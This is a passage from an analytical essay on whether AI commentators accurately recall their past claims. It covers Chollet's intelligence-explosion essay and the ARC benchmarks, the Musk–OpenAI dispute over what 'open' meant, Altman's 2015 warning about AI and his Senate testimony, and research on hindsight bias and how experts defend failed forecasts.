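Critics also accuse people who doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion of raising their standards as AI improves. François Chollet, the software engineer who created the Keras neural network library, argued against an intelligence explosion in 2017. Two years later he published a set of puzzles called ARC, which he hoped would measure machine intelligence better than chess or video games do. AI systems now score very highly on ARC and on two harder tests that followed it, but Chollet and his colleagues say that high scores don't show that AGI has arrived. Critics reply that Chollet and his colleagues used to expect more of a machine that could solve the puzzles.

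### The 2017 essay

Like Hanson, Chollet doubted that one AI would suddenly outpace everyone else, but he based his argument on the nature of intelligence. Yudkowsky answered him that December in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which quotes much of the essay. Yudkowsky gives the title of Chollet's essay as "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", but others cite it with "implausibility", which suits its arguments better.

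Chollet argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because an octopus's intelligence is specialized for being an octopus and a human's for being human. He doubted that a newborn human brain would survive more than a few days in an octopus's body. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over every possible problem. He also pointed out that people with extraordinary IQs don't take over the world, and concluded that our surroundings are our main limitation.

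Third, Chollet argued that civilisation already improves itself through books, computers and science. This loop has run for a very long time, and he thought it had produced only steady progress because whenever one part of a system improves, another becomes the bottleneck. He asked whether superhuman AIs could develop AI greater than themselves, and answered, "No, no more than any of us can."

Yudkowsky replied that the theorem counts worlds without any patterns, and we don't live in one. He gave the example of a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, Laplace's rule puts the chance of another head at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), so after 150 heads and 75 tails it is 151/227, or about two-thirds. Someone who always says 73% will do well with one coin, but someone who uses Laplace's rule can learn the bias of any coin in a few hundred flips. A person is more general still, because she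 would notice if the coin kept repeating heads, tails, tails. He argued that people are more general than octopuses in the same way, and that this is why people have walked on the Moon.

Yudkowsky replied to the point about people with high IQs that humans are too alike for the cleverest of them to show where the limits are. The smartest chimpanzee's inability to build a rocket didn't show that no human would build one. These are good answers to Chollet's first two arguments. Yudkowsky's answer on bottlenecks was weaker. He pointed to the exponential growth of the world economy, which does refute Chollet's claim that self-improving systems can't grow exponentially, but growth of a few per cent a year isn't an explosion. He also broadly agreed that science had made only linear progress recently, and blamed bureaucracy.

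Chollet has since put the essay's argument more mildly in interviews. He said the opinion had brought him a lot of pushback, and that he had been questioning the idea and the reasoning behind it. In AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, he calls recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" but says it typically doesn't lead to an explosion, because improving one part of a system makes another part a bottleneck. In 2017 he had written that such systems "cannot achieve exponential progress in practice". "Typically" is weaker than "cannot", although people speak more loosely than they write. He gives the same reason as in the essay and doesn't claim that the essay meant something else.

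### What a machine that solved ARC would show

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defined intelligence as how efficiently a learner turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at unfamiliar tasks. If two people who know equally little about chess reach the same standard, one after fifty games and the other after five thousand, the first is more intelligent by this definition, at least at learning chess. A company can therefore make a program very skilled without making it very intelligent, by training it on millions of games.

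Chollet still held that intelligence is always relative to some range of tasks. He proposed comparing machines with people over the range of tasks that people can handle, so he could write about "human-like general intelligence" in 2019 without contradicting what he had written about octopuses.

ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, contains 1,000 puzzles. Each shows about three pairs of small coloured grids, with an unstated rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern or to extend a diagonal line so that it bounces off an obstacle. The test-taker then sees a new first grid and has three attempts to draw the second, with no partial credit. The puzzles need no language and no facts about the world. Chollet kept 200 of them private so that nobody could prepare for them. He reported that no existing technique, including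 deep learning, seemed able to tackle ARC.

Chollet then said that a human-level ARC solver would represent "the ability to program an AI from demonstrations ..." to do many tasks that normally need "human-level, human-like fluid intelligence". Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason about something new rather than use what you already know. He also expected the solver's range of abilities to be close to that of human thought. His evidence was that people who do well on IQ tests, which resemble ARC, tend to do well at other mental tasks.

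This was rather weak evidence by Chollet's own standards. Earlier in the paper, he responds to the complaint that critics of AI move the goalposts whenever a machine masters something like chess. He says a person who plays chess well must have used general intelligence to learn it, but we can't assume the same of a machine. We also can't assume it of a machine that does well on an IQ test.

Chollet warned that his claims about ARC were "highly speculative" and "may well prove fully incorrect", just as the AI pioneer Allen Newell had been wrong to hope in 1973 that progress in chess would lead to broader abilities. He was especially worried that somebody would find an unintelligent shortcut. He also acknowledged that nobody had shown that a good score predicted anything outside the test, that 1,000 puzzles might overlap too much, and that scoring each answer as right or wrong was crude. He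 called ARC "a work in progress, not a definitive solution", promised to add puzzles, and suggested that a better version might let the test-taker experiment and get feedback. He expected progress on ARC to show whether his claims were true.

### ARC Prize and o3

In June 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop, a software entrepreneur, launched ARC Prize, a competition with a grand prize for an efficient, open-source program that scored 85% on ARC, by then called "ARC-AGI". *On the Dwarkesh Chollet Podcast*, one listener's summary of an interview from the launch, reports that the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, was happy that a sceptic of LLMs had set a fixed standard instead of changing it as models improved. So at least one well-informed person expected it to mean something if an LLM met that standard.

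*OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), which Chollet wrote for ARC Prize, reports that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on a set of 100 private puzzles. With about 172 times as much computing, it scored 87.5%, which was above the prize threshold, though it was neither open-source nor efficient. ARC Prize later estimated that the first run cost $26 a puzzle and the second $4,560, while a person would do one for about $5. OpenAI had also trained o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles.

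When o3, an expensive system, did well, ARC Prize announced that entrants would have to report efficiency, using cost as a first approximation. Chollet had already suggested in 2019 that systems be compared by the computing or energy they use, so he did not invent the idea to keep o3 out.

Chollet called o3's result on the ARC test "a genuine breakthrough" and said that everyone would need to update their intuitions about AI. But he wrote that the test was "not an acid test for AGI", and that he and his colleagues had said so dozens of times that year. He didn't think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He proposed instead that AGI will have arrived when nobody can make up tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

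Chollet's explanation of how o3 works also restates his earlier view, in a way. In 2019 he expected a solver to search through small computer programs written in a special language, with basic ideas such as objects and counting built in by hand. In 2024 he wrote that o3 was in effect searching through programs too, except that they were chains of reasoning in ordinary English. This lets him treat a language model's success as support for his own approach. He admits that he is speculating about o3, and he names two important differences from what he had described before. Its "programs" can't be run and checked directly, and it learned to write them from human examples.

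In January 2025 Chollet wrote on Bluesky that people didn't appreciate how simple the first ARC was. He said he had designed it as the "simplest, most basic assessment of fluid intelligence possible". In his view, a system that passed had more than zero fluid intelligence, but passing showed little about how close it was to a human.

### The second and third tests

In the article about o3, Chollet had announced the next two tests. ARC-AGI-2 would use the same kind of grid, and he said it had been in preparation since 2022. He predicted that o3 might score under 30% on it, even with a lot of computing, while a smart person would score over 95%. A forum post titled *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reports the result. The prediction held up well, although OpenAI has said that the o3 it released in April 2025 wasn't the version ARC Prize had tested.

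Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that 1,455 teams entered the 2025 competition and that the best scored 24% on the private puzzles. AI companies, which can spend far more, soon did better. Alberto writes in a newsletter article, *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, that by the following July the new OpenAI model scored over 90% on both the first and second ARC tests.

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize (2026) launched on 25 March, is a set of small games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it. In Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, Chollet says that even top models score below 1%, and that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI. Alberto gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version of GPT-5.6.

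In September, Greg Kamradt reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for OpenAI's new model in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The games were the same, but the harnesses were different. A harness is the software that connects a model to a game and controls what the model can carry over from one move to the next. ARC Prize's Standard harness let Astra keep only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also kept its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations so that it could reuse earlier work. At its maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter, so changing the harness raised the score by about 36 points.

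Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, is right that the two scores aren't comparable, but the headline overstates the harness's role. Hacker News commenter intenex quotes ARC Prize's estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol would have scored about 30% with the second kind of harness. If that estimate is right, a better harness would take the older model from 8% to about 30%, and the better model accounts for the rest of the increase, to 99.9%. Astra also needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

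ARC Prize still didn't call this AGI. According to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*, a Japanese news report, ARC Prize said that the games are a limited test in closed environments and that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. This view predates Astra. In Push to Talk's earlier article *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, Lukas Donkers, a game developer who worked on the test, says that solving it wouldn't mean we have AGI, but that as long as nobody has solved it, we can be confident that we don't.

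However, a test like that can't do what Semafor promised in its headline. On Donkers's account, ARC-AGI-3 could show only that AGI hadn't arrived, just as taking a patient's temperature can show that he is ill but not that he is healthy. Chollet was more careful in his own remark to the press, which commits him to calling the jump from under 1% to 62.7% real progress.

### The charge against the 2019 wording

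One critic compared Chollet to someone who says only a general intelligence could win at chess and then, after Deep Blue wins, says the real test is Go. The critic quoted the abstract of Chollet's 2019 paper, which argues that ARC can measure "a human-like form of general fluid intelligence" and allow fair comparisons of "general intelligence" between AI systems and people. Chollet's defenders reply that he always regarded solving ARC as necessary for AGI but not sufficient.

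The paper supports the defenders' claim that Chollet never equated ARC with general intelligence. In it, he distinguishes three levels of ability to deal with the unfamiliar. He identifies the highest, "extreme generalization", with general intelligence, and says that ARC is designed to measure the level below it. So he did not say in 2019 that any machine that solved ARC would be AGI.

The critics' argument doesn't depend on Chollet having said that. He had suggested that a human-level ARC solver would have something like human fluid intelligence, with a range close to ours. Five years later he said that passing the test reveals little about how close a system is to human intelligence. These claims can't both be right. He could reply that o3 wasn't a human-level solver, since it missed puzzles that people find easy, but his later remark, made on Bluesky, was about what passing means for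 any system.

His description of the design as the most basic test possible doesn't fit the paper well either. In 2019 he reported that a typical person could solve most of the puzzles without training, but also that many were "intellectually challenging". He had used three people with high IQs to check that every puzzle had a solution. The wording on ARC Prize's website has changed in a similar way. Its *Leaderboard* now describes the first two tests as having measured "passive fluid intelligence", whereas in 2019 Chollet used "general" instead of "passive".

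ARC's promotion encouraged people to expect more of the test. Chollet denied that it was an acid test for AGI, but in the same article he called it the only benchmark designed specifically to measure adaptability to novelty, and said that ARC Prize aimed to be a "North Star towards AGI". The test's name raised expectations more than either phrase. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, wrote that success on the test isn't proof of AGI, "despite the name of the task". In the 2019 paper, Chollet had complained that people mistook Alan Turing's imitation game for a literal test of intelligence, when Turing had meant it mainly as a device in an argument. Chollet can't say quite the same about ARC, because he offered it as a measurement.

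Some evidence now supports Chollet's fear of shortcuts. In *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), Cognizant reports that it trained a tiny model only on ARC data, in about four hours on a single chip, and that the model solved about 76% of one public set of puzzles. The figure is the company's own, and the public puzzles are easier to prepare for than the private ones. But nobody would expect such a model to do a wide range of human tasks, and it scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the same worry about Chollet's whole approach, that the tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. *PotARCin* (2026) similarly asks whether a model that draws the right grid has learned a rule it can reuse in closely related tasks.

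Replacing a test that has stopped being useful isn't moving the goalposts. Suppose a driving examiner prints a leaflet saying that anyone who passes his test can probably drive anywhere, and that he will make the test harder if people find tricks. If they find tricks and he makes it harder, he has done what he said he would. But if he then says he only ever meant to check whether people could start the car, he is misdescribing the leaflet.

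Chollet's account of the first ARC test counts against him, but the new tests do not. He announced in 2019 that he would revise ARC, and the interactive games of 2026 resemble the improvement he suggested then. He also guessed in 2019 that a system that solved the first test would think much as people do, and he warned that this guess might be wrong. He could therefore easily have said that he was wrong about the systems that solved it.

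## What OpenAI's founders meant by "open" and by "greatest threat"

Chollet's critics had to rely mostly on what he had published. OpenAI's founders also left private emails, many of which became public after co-founder Elon Musk sued the company in 2024. Musk and OpenAI now disagree about what "open" in its name meant, and both have given their accounts with a lot of money at stake.

On 11 December 2015, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever announced OpenAI in *Introducing OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2015) as a nonprofit research company that aimed to "build value for everyone rather than shareholders". They said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work as papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents with the world. They didn't promise that it would publish everything, and they didn't explain its name or use the term "open source", which means that anyone may see, use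 and change a program's code.

One sentence of the announcement has changed since 2015. On OpenAI's website today, the founders want AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015), which reprinted the text on launch day for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, ends that phrase with "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes the same words from OpenAI's website a day later, so the original almost certainly included "safely". The change is odd because "safely" was the clearest hint in the announcement that the founders might hold something back, and anyone who reads only the current page will think they promised more than they did.

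### "Totally OK to not share the science"

In his lawsuit, Musk accused Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Brockman of breaking a promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. In *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, OpenAI (2024) replied that Musk had "understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI". As evidence, it quoted a January 2016 email from Sutskever, to which Musk had replied "Yup". Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He explained that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, "but it's totally OK to not share the science".

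OpenAI ended its quotation there, with an ellipsis. As VentureBeat reported, Sutskever had added in brackets that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" in the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI didn't hide the remark, since it had posted copies of the emails, but it left those words out of the passage that most people would read.

The exchange began when someone, whose name the published copies omit, wrote to congratulate Musk on landing a rocket. The writer then complained that Musk and his colleagues had been giving interviews "extolling the virtues of open sourcing AI", which might make the world more dangerous, and linked to the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's essay *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) on Slate Star Codex.

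Alexander imagines that in the 1920s some powerful people worry that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. They invent a bomb that anyone can build out of car parts and send instructions to every household. But a bomb built slightly wrong will blow up half the world, and within a week such mistakes have destroyed both halves.

His argument about AI imagines a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is confident that it's safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Skipping the tests saves time, so Dr. Amoral will win if they start at the same point. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would join Dr. Good and give him a long lead. Openness removes that lead and lets the least careful developer set the pace for everyone, because Dr. Amoral can download what Dr. Good publishes and switch on a dangerous AI while Dr. Good is still testing.

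This argument depends on AI being hard to control and on a hard takeoff, Alexander's term for much the same thing as Yudkowsky's foom. He grants that if progress is slow and control is easy, there will be many roughly equal AIs, and sharing the technology could stop one owner from becoming too powerful. A reply, *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, defends open source by denying the hard takeoff. It argues that the first human-level AI will need more computing power than most institutions have, so a project would be hard to keep secret, and governments could stop it.

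Sutskever answered within an hour of Musk forwarding the complaint. He summarised the essay's argument without disputing it, then said that OpenAI should become less open later. His email might therefore record a concession to Alexander rather than what the founders meant when they announced OpenAI three weeks earlier.

Older emails make it very hard to argue that OpenAI invented the limits on openness for the lawsuit. In *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman tells Musk in June 2015 that they would have "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". Musk replied, "Agree on all". In an email from that November, released in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024), Altman planned a bylaw requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Altman's emails are better evidence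 than Sutskever's because he wrote them before the announcement and before anyone had criticised it.

### What the founders told everyone else

Altman was much less careful in public. In an interview about the launch, which Alexander quotes, the journalist Steven Levy asked him whether OpenAI's work might surpass human intelligence. Altman said he expected it to, "but it will just be open source and useable by everyone". He added that anyone who adapted OpenAI's work could keep their changes private, but "any of the work that we do will be available to everyone".

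This conflicts directly with the 2024 interpretation, at least as an account of what the public could have known. Levy had asked about AI smarter than people, and Altman had said it would be open source. Altman may have been speaking loosely, and "useable by everyone" fits Sutskever's definition well enough, but "open source" does not.

Levy also asked whether a villain he called Dr. Evil could use the technology. Musk said they had debated this quite a bit. Altman answered that many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor, but that nothing could counteract a single AI far more powerful than the rest. So the founders had considered the danger of sharing and offered wide access as part of the solution. Altman's answer did not suggest that OpenAI would stop sharing once the technology became dangerous.

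Reporters understood the announcement in much the same way. On launch day, Higginbotham (2015) wrote in *Fortune*, in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, that OpenAI would make any advances publicly available. Alexander thought the founders were choosing open source at the expense of safety. Musk's correspondent got the same impression from the interviews, and Sutskever's reply doesn't suggest that anyone had misunderstood them.

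OpenAI's formal documents were more mixed. Its 2015 certificate of incorporation committed it to seek to open source its technology for the public benefit "when applicable", which left it a lot of discretion. In its 2016 tax filing, as the programmer Simon Willison found, OpenAI wrote that it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". Fortune (2026) reports the same mission for 2017, but OpenAI shortened it in 2018. Sharing plans along the way goes further than sharing the eventual benefits, even if "capabilities" meant finished products.

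The drafts of the announcement help explain why people got this impression. Three days before the launch, Musk sent Altman an opening in which OpenAI's philosophy was "to disseminate AI technology as broadly as possible". Altman's revision kept the phrase about disseminating the technology, and neither draft mentioned safety. The published version used the weaker "distributed" and added "safely". Musk thought the opening was extremely important because the press would quote it, and wrote that the "whole point of this release is to attract top talent". A few weeks later, Sutskever gave the same reason for sharing everything. The founders wanted researchers to find OpenAI's openness attractive, so they can't blame the public's understanding on careless reading.

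The best evidence for OpenAI's side is an answer that Brockman drafted in March 2016 for a fact checker at *Wired*, who had asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Brockman wrote that this was the best approach in the short term, but that later it might be better "not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". In every case, he wrote, OpenAI would give away all the benefits. He sent the draft to Musk, who said it sounded good.

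This statement to a journalist repeats Sutskever's distinction. It came three months after the announcement, so we can't use it to interpret what Altman had said at the launch. But it shows that at least one founder was willing to explain the limits outside the company years before any lawsuit.

### What a private email can prove

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it said its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" and that it would share any patents with the world. Three weeks later, Ilya Sutskever wrote to his fellow founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science." The email proves that the founders had considered becoming less open early on, but it doesn't prove that people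 who later complained had misunderstood the name. Sutskever also wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term "for recruitment purposes," which gives researchers who joined because of that openness some reason to feel cheated.

Sutskever's email is good evidence of what Sutskever thought. He wrote it quickly, to colleagues, apparently without expecting a court to read it, and it included a slightly embarrassing remark about recruitment. He sent it to Musk, Altman and Brockman, so they all had the chance to object. It is weaker evidence of what Musk thought, who replied "Yup" five minutes later. That most naturally means he agreed with all of the email's claims, but he may not have thought hard about each one. The public couldn't read the email in 2015, so it doesn't show what the announcement conveyed to them.

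OpenAI's 2024 claim was mainly about what Musk understood, and the emails support it well. But a researcher who joined because of the interviews, or a donor who read the tax filing, could accept everything in the emails and still say OpenAI had told them something else.

The email also justifies only some kinds of secrecy. Sutskever worried that an unscrupulous person with enormous computing power might use OpenAI's research to build an unsafe AI. According to KTVU's *Live updates* from the trial, OpenAI removed the "open source" mission from its certificate in 2022, and Altman said this was because it didn't want to accelerate its competitors. That could be the same worry if the competitors are careless, but it could also be an ordinary commercial motive, which a nonprofit with no duty to shareholders wasn't supposed to have.

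### What the trial settled

The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. According to *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial* (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, 2026), Musk testified that he had thought of the name OpenAI and that "open" stood for "open source". He may well have chosen the name for that reason. In November 2015 Brockman had told him that the others were looking for a new name and would love his input. But the other founders didn't necessarily mean the same thing by "open", and Musk had replied "Yup" when Sutskever defined it differently. Like OpenAI's reply in 2024, Musk's testimony was a later interpretation, and it fits the old emails less well than that reply does.

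OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury there was no record of anyone promising Musk that OpenAI would open-source everything, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. That claim covers only promises to Musk. In the interview that he and Musk gave Levy, Altman made Musk no such promise, but he did tell the public that OpenAI's work would be available to everyone.

Savitt also questioned Musk about the "yup" email. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, he asked whether Musk's AI company, xAI, had open-sourced its advanced models. "No, but it will," Musk said. In closing arguments, Savitt's colleague Sarah Eddy said that if Musk believed AGI had to come from an open-source nonprofit, he would have set xAI up as one. That is a reasonable test of what Musk believes now but a poor test of what he meant in 2015, since he had eight years to change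 his mind before he founded xAI.

The jury heard little about the reason Sutskever had given for OpenAI becoming less open. Fortune (2026) reports that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told both sides not to discuss AI's dangers to humanity, because "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". Sutskever had defined "open" in response to an argument about those risks, though her instruction may have been sensible for a dispute about a charity.

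In May a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that the judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims. The time limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. Musk complained that he had lost on "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. He is right that the verdict doesn't decide whether OpenAI broke a promise, or what "open" meant.

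### Extinction or unemployment

Altman's other disputed text is the blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*, published in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch. He began by calling the development of superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". When Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read this sentence back to him. "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs," Blumenthal said. He added that jobs were his own biggest nightmare in the long term, and asked what Altman's was and whether he shared that concern.

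Altman answered the part about jobs but didn't say what his biggest nightmare was or what he had meant in 2015. According to the transcript, he expected a significant effect on jobs that was very hard to predict, and believed there would be much better jobs in the end. He said people should think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature", and that it was good at doing tasks, not whole jobs.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, another witness, gave his own views on employment and then said he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear. Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is", he said, and he thought it was relevant to find out. Blumenthal invited Altman to respond, and Altman said his worst fears were that the field, the technology and the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways. "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite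 wrong," he added.

The post confirms that Marcus was right, because Altman's argument is about extinction and does not involve employment. Altman opens by comparing AI with an engineered virus, which he thinks is more certain to happen but unlikely to kill every human. He then explains how a machine might kill everyone without being evil, using the argument about resources that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had illustrated with paperclips. He compares this to washing our hands, which we do without wishing the bacteria any harm.

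Altman's private emails are consistent with the post. In May 2015 he told Musk he had been "thinking a lot about whether it's possible to stop humanity from developing AI" and had concluded that it almost definitely wasn't. A month later he wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement" of the new project. People who are mainly worried about jobs don't usually begin by asking whether anyone can stop the technology, though he may have been worried about unemployment too.

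Blumenthal therefore misread the sentence, and Altman let the mistake pass, though he never said that he had meant jobs. Blumenthal had practically invited him to talk about jobs, and his remark about GPT-4 is compatible with the post, which was about machines smarter than people. But Altman had two chances to explain the sentence, the second after Marcus had pointed out that he hadn't done so, and he still spoke of "significant harm" rather than the end of humanity.

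He may have thought that talk of extinction would sound absurd in a Senate hearing, or distract from the rules he was there to discuss. He hadn't given up the idea, because two weeks later he signed a public statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that called reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority. His blog is a better guide than his May testimony to what he had meant in 2015.

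## How accurately people report what they used to think

An author without old private emails like Altman's must rely partly on memory to explain what he meant. Psychologists have spent about fifty years testing how well people remember their own past opinions.

### Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union

In February 1972, just before President Richard Nixon's visit to China, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth gave Israeli university students a list of fifteen possible outcomes, such as Nixon meeting Mao Zedong at least once or announcing that the trip had been a success. The students gave each outcome a probability from 0 to 100%. Students also did this for Nixon's visit to the Soviet Union that May, where the possible outcomes included a joint space programme and the arrest of Soviet Jews trying to speak to him.

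Nobody told the students they would hear about these forecasts again. Some got a second questionnaire about two weeks after the first, and others after several months. They had to repeat the probabilities they had given or, if they couldn't remember, put down what they would have said on the eve of the trip. They then marked which events they believed had happened.

In *I Knew It Would Happen*, the report behind their 1975 journal article, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) found that about three-quarters of 116 students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. The effect was much weaker for events students believed hadn't happened. For those, 57% mostly remembered giving lower probabilities than they had, which is close enough to half that it could easily be chance.

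Fischhoff and Beyth also fitted lines to the typical answers. Based on these lines, a student who had first rated an event at 20% would later recall a rating of about 61% if he thought the event had happened, and about 20% if he thought it hadn't. These figures are rough because some of the points used to fit the lines are based on five answers or fewer.

Misremembering in this way made the past look less surprising. Students believed that a tenth of the events they had rated at 0% had happened, so they had been badly surprised several times. But they remembered giving ratings below 30% to very few of the events that happened. Fischhoff and Beyth worried that someone who gave an event 30% and remembers giving it 50% may conclude that he more or less expected it, and so not ask what was wrong with his reasoning.

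People are often right to think an event more likely once it has happened. Suppose you draw four balls from an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue, putting each one back, and get two of each colour. Laplace's rule puts the chance of blue on the next draw at 3/6, or 50%. If that ball is blue, the chance of blue on the following draw rises to 4/7, or about 57%, because you have learned something about the urn. But you would be wrong to remember having said 57% before the fifth draw.

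Fischhoff and Beyth suggest that people make this mistake because they start from what they think now and don't adjust enough for what they didn't know at the time. Knowing the outcome also changes which facts seem important, and people tend to forget or reinterpret those that don't fit. Writing down a forecast didn't seem to protect the students much, since others who had made no forecast and had to say what they would have predicted showed much the same pattern.

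### How large the effect is

Psychologists call this hindsight bias. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, someone who knows the outcome will give it a higher probability than someone who doesn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), an older analysis of 122 studies, found a correlation of 0.17 and called it small. At that size, knowing the outcome explains about 3% of the variation in people's answers.

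Both teams found larger effects when experimenters used almanac questions, which ask about obscure facts. Blank, Musch and Pohl mention one about whether the story of Aladdin came from Persia or China. Effects were smaller for real events, which are closer to what AI writers have to remember. Guilbault and colleagues found that effects were no smaller in studies where experimenters had tried to reduce the bias.

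More recent attempts to repeat the early work have had mixed results. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), Chen and colleagues closely repeated another of Fischhoff's experiments, published in 1975, with 890 people and found the bias again. But *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists that success beside two failures, one from 2025. People in the 1975 experiment judged events after hearing the outcome and had made no forecasts of their own to remember, so the failures don't directly undermine the Nixon study. They are still a reason not to exaggerate the bias, and a tendency of this size can't show that any particular author has misremembered.

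In an early essay, *Hindsight bias*, Yudkowsky cites the Nixon study and tells readers, "You have to write down your predictions in advance." A parable about a burning building doesn't follow this good advice very well, because it gives later readers no probability to check.

Critics can suffer from hindsight bias too. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, point out that many countries' laws let a court judge a defendant only on what he could reasonably have known when he acted, and that people routinely find this hard when they know an accident followed. Someone who has used GPT-4 may likewise think that everybody should have seen in 2007 that machines would learn values from text. Barnett, too, is relying on memory when he describes what people commonly believed around 2015.

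### Students who changed their minds about busing

An author may also misremember what he used to think because he has changed his mind, even if nothing has happened to prove him right or wrong. *Our Secret Attitude Changes*, an article on a psychology website, describes the best-known experiment on this, in which George Goethals and Richard Reckman (1973) asked high school students for their opinions on social issues, including whether busing children to school would help with racial integration.

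A couple of weeks later, some of the students discussed busing in small groups. Everyone in a group had started on the same side, except for one student whom the experimenters had prepared to argue against the rest. He was persuasive, and many of the others moved towards his view. The experimenters then asked them to recall their original answers, and warned them that they would check. The students tended to remember their original opinions as much closer to their new ones than they had been. Students who hadn't been through a discussion remembered theirs quite accurately.

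*The Retrieval of Attitude-Relevant Information From Memory* (Wood, 1982) refers to a similar result from 1970, in which people who had just changed their attitudes recalled their earlier ones as being like their current ones. One explanation, from the psychologist Daryl Bem, is that people often can't recall an attitude directly, so they work it out from whatever evidence they have, and the most obvious evidence of what they thought last month is what they think today.

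These are different errors, and an author could make both. Suppose that in 2007 a writer thought it fairly likely that AIs would understand people, and worried about several dangers. After seeing that GPT-4 understands people rather well, he may remember having been certain that AIs would. If he now worries about only one of those dangers, he may remember it as the one he always had in mind.

He needn't be lying in either case. The busing students knew that the experimenters had their old answers, so a lie would have been pointless. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham also found an asymmetry in hindsight bias, which suggested to them that the bias comes mainly from how people think rather than from a wish to look clever. Wanting to have been right may give a writer a further reason to misremember, but he can misremember without it. If his friends changed their minds along with him, they may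 sincerely confirm his account and be wrong too.

### How experts defend failed forecasts

People can also remember a forecast correctly but argue that it wasn't really wrong. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied this in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), using forecasts he had collected from political experts over many years. He examined whether experts changed their beliefs as much as they should have when events contradicted their forecasts.

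Before the event, an expert says how likely an outcome is if her own view is right, and how likely it is if a rival view is right. These answers determine how much her confidence should change afterwards. Suppose she is 80% sure of her own view, and says that a certain outcome has a 20% chance if she is right and a 60% chance if her rival is. If it happens, her confidence should fall to 0.16/(0.16 + 0.12), or about 57%. When the outcome favoured the rival view, experts generally lowered their confidence less than their own estimates implied they should. Hedgehogs, Tetlock's name for people who explain a great deal with one big idea, were worse at updating than foxes, who draw on many ideas. Several of the writers in these AI disputes are best known for one big idea.

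Tetlock also catalogued the arguments that experts used to avoid changing their minds. According to a summary of the book by CXO Advisory, an investment research site, these included being off on timing, close calls and bad luck. For example, an expert who predicted that Quebec would leave Canada by 2000 could say that she was wrong only about the timing, because it will leave eventually. She could also say that it nearly left, which is true, because the separatists lost the 1995 referendum by about one percentage point.

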